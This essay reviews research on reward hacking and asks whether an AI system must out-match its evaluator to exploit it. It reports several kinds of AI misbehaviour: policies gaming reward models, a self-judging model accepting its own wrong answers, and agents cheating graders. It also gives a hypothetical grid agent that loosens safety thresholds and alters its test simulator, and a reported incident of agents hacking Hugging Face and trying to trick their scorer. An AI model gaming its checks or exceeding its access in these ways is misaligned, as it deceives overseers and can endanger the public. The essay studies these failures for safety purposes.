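*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to repair a reward model on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. The reward model scored the policy's answers, and a separate benchmark estimated their true quality. In some runs, a large language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five steps, looked for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote at most one new penalty. Another model checked every answer against the current penalties, and each match reduced the answer's reward by 0.5.

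| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, so a reviewer has to compare many replies to see the problem. In the run with penalties, the habit spread the same way until a penalty was added for it.

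The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. Scores still ended slightly below their best, though this may partly be chance, since the best of many measurements tends to be partly luck.

The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. They retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that counted against the habits they had found, then trained a policy against it. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so this test did not reveal either one's weaknesses. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise warns that accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not ensure a useful reward once the policy changes.

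Repeated retraining worked better in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They updated the reward model with new feedback and retrained the policy over several rounds, and exploitation tended to decrease from one round to the next. However, several ways of choosing the policy's starting point for each round often failed to undo exploitation from earlier rounds. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once and then froze it, which gave the policy another fixed target. *CoRe* (2026) avoids a fixed target when training a video generator by continually refitting the reward model to the generator's latest samples.

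These experiments test repair rather than exploitation without a gap, because the policy could be much larger than its evaluator. In the story-writing task, the policy had 35 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) is more relevant to the gap question, because the same model wrote and judged the answers. During long training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept as judge, and its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the right answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A few trusted answers were enough without a more capable judge, but many tasks have no such answers. Having the judge commit to its own answer first and adding a debating critic can also protect a judge without replacing it.

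### Where repair falls short

A repair may not work beyond the cases its designers studied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions on a small sample until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set, which covered 54 code repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%.

Repairing an evaluator can also select for exploits that are harder to detect. If an overseer penalises nine forms of an exploit and misses a tenth, training still rewards the tenth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new and better-hidden form of exploitation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes regular audits during training and a grader that gave no reward for confirmed cheating. The developers report that confirmed cheating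 stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but that figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that both exploitation and defences against it can spread across domains. They trained one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and another to detect its exploits. A model trained to exploit rewards for code also became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery. But a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, so an overseer may not have to discover every exploit separately.

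An overseer may also understand an exploit and still fail to fix it, as with KataGo's ring trick, because an attacker needs only one new weakness that the overseer hasn't covered.

The overseer's willingness to act does not depend on the system's ability. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas Facebook held back a fix to its ranking measure that could have reduced engagement. An overseer's unwillingness to act is the clearest way for exploitation to last without a gap, since an exploit that earns the overseer money can continue for years, however simple the system is. Defenders of the gap view can rightly point out that such an overseer is still in control and could stop the exploit whenever it chose, but this doesn't help the users, who cannot change the ranking formula.

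### When a flawed objective leads to catastrophe

A brief exploit could still matter if it did enough damage before anyone stopped it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. The agent in the paper knows how its environment works and chooses the plan that scores highest on a proxy, which differs from the true reward its designer cares about.

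One definition of catastrophe compares two cases. In the first, a machine acts with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot run by a random neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world to achieve it. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two cases, which makes it worse for the designer than the useless robot.

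Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

Information ≥ D / p

Here p is an upper bound on the probability that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between the safety threshold and a baseline close to the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as that baseline approaches zero.

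Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them because most would be unattainable. However, their theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, but leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

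A second result, called Goldilocks' law, concerns weaker agents. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can produce a better result than the useless robot if something limits how hard the agent optimises. In the model, this limit is a penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour, much like the penalty developers use to keep a policy near its starting point. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how a designer would find them.

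This counts against the idea that a limited system could cause a catastrophe, since the danger in the model comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". But that danger depends on how well the agent knows its environment and how fully it optimises, and the model doesn't compare the agent's competence with the designer's. Even a designer more capable than the agent could therefore face a catastrophe if she gave it a fixed proxy.

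The theorem also applies only to objectives that the designer sets in advance. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure once she has found it, but argue there are too many possible ones to list beforehand. They leave open whether continually updating the objective would prevent catastrophe, so their result does not refute the repair argument.

### Harm from selection alone

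El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that selecting for a flawed measure can do harm even without a capable agent. They model the measure as the true goal plus an error, and study how the measure and the goal are related among the highest-scoring candidates.

With normally distributed errors, the correlation among these candidates falls very slowly towards zero. If the errors follow a heavier-tailed power law and extreme values of the goal are rarer than extreme errors, the correlation turns negative. In the worst case, where the most extreme errors occur among the worst outcomes, there is no limit to how bad the selected outcome can be.

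A high overall correlation offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. The guide may be too cautious, because in one of their examples harm began only when selection was far stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a recommender that consists of a single number, which determines how far it adjusts its suggestions after each response from the user. The measure used to score it underestimates how much past suggestions change what the user wants. Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the one that scored highest gave the user less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best version gave, even though the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The recommender is too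 simple to outwit its evaluator, so greater capability can't explain the loss. But the size of the loss depends heavily on how they define satisfaction, which falls by half if a suggestion misses the user's current preference by about 0.003. They do not regard the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

Their worst case also requires that disastrous outcomes be among the candidates. A recommender that only chooses videos cannot cut off a city's electricity, however strictly a company selects it. The potential damage therefore depends on what a system controls, and people can give control to a system that is not very capable.

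Marklund and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its work. Altering the simulator takes skill, but a simple program could loosen the thresholds too, by trying different values and keeping whichever produced the fewest outages.

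Suppose looser thresholds cut shutdowns from 100 a year to 20 but raise the annual chance of a severe blackout from 0.1% to 5%. The shutdown count improves at once, and there is a 95% chance that the first year passes without a severe blackout. The grid's engineers know far more than the program and could foresee the danger if they examined the thresholds, but not if they checked only the number of shutdowns. Serious harm in this case requires a system that controls something dangerous and a disaster too rare to show up in the measure before it happens, but it doesn't require a capability gap.

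A system can also do a great deal of harm by reaching many people. If a chatbot had 500 million users and its flattery seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, it would harm 50,000 people.

### Gradual loss through measured goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could gradually lose control, at first without any single disaster. He argues that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A system can learn to persuade someone by trying many approaches and seeing which work, but this won't teach it to help her find out what is true. Similarly, police can lower reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crimes. As machine learning improves, Christiano expects easily measured goals to displace the others.

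Christiano accepts that noticing problems and improving the proxies will work "for a while". But he expects systems to become too complex for people to correct by reasoning alone. Overseers would then have to make repairs by trial and error too, which would require another easily measured goal. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

The early part of this account does not require a capability gap, and Christiano compares it to corporate lobbying against the public interest. The later part does require one, because he expects human reasoning to become too weak to compete with the systems' manipulation. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he argued that delegating work to 100 billion AI workers would create a collective much more powerful than people, who would eventually be unable to reverse the changes. In his essay, he also describes AI systems that seek influence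 for themselves, and says that suppressing them requires "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway stage would last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly all control. Facebook's record suggests that a halfway stage can last longer than Shulman expected, because a company may know how to reduce a problem and choose not to. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

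### Helper systems that other systems can exploit

Exploitation without a gap might also lead to catastrophe by disabling a safeguard. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that most plans for aligning an advanced AI system use helper systems, such as reward models and model judges, to train or check it. It argues that current machine-learning systems are exploitable by default, even when they outperform people, and cites KataGo as an example.

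If a helper's score is the main system's training reward, the main system might learn to exploit the helper faster than people could correct it. FAR.AI adds that the attacker might be only "a relatively stupid optimization process", meaning the training algorithm. It considers the risk high when a helper provides the reward, but lower when the main system learns by imitation or when people use the helper only for auditing. It subjectively estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society.

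A system can cause serious harm by fooling its judge even if it is no more capable than the judge, but it does have to be capable of doing that harm afterwards. A weak model can do little damage even if it fools its judge. The risk is greater with a model that people plan to put in charge of important work, because fooling the judge could hide faults that would cause harm once the model was in charge. An overseer can lower this risk by using several judges, but only if they don't all have the same weaknesses. Zhou's three judges did.

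Greenblatt (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they also spent days trying to trick the scorer that evaluated them. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The incident doesn't settle whether an AI system must be more capable than its evaluator to exploit it, because the summary doesn't compare the agents' ability with the scorer's. The agents also worked on the scorer deliberately, instead of finding its weaknesses through blind selection.

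### Three claims and what they assume

People who say that an AI system can be dangerous without being more capable than its evaluator may be making any of three claims, each with its own premises.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Exploitation can occur without a gap | The evaluator makes a repeatable mistake that earns more approval than good work. The system sometimes produces the behaviour that triggers it, and selection continues long enough for the behaviour to spread. |
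| Exploitation can last without a gap | In addition, repair fails for a reason other than the system's superior ability. The errors may stay hidden, nobody may look for them, new exploits may appear faster than fixes, or the overseer may not want to act. |
| Exploitation can cause a catastrophe without a gap | Exploitation occurs, and the behaviour it rewards can do severe harm because of what the system controls or how many people it reaches. The harm happens before repair or is impossible to undo, and no other safeguard prevents it. |

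Exploitation does not have to last to be catastrophic. A single blackout could do enough damage, while a feed can waste people's evenings for years without causing a catastrophe. Whether the premises about catastrophe hold depends mostly on how much people entrust to a system and whether they can take it back. A capability gap could make exploitation last longer and do more harm, but a small gap would not make a system safe if it controlled something dangerous and nobody checked how it earned approval.
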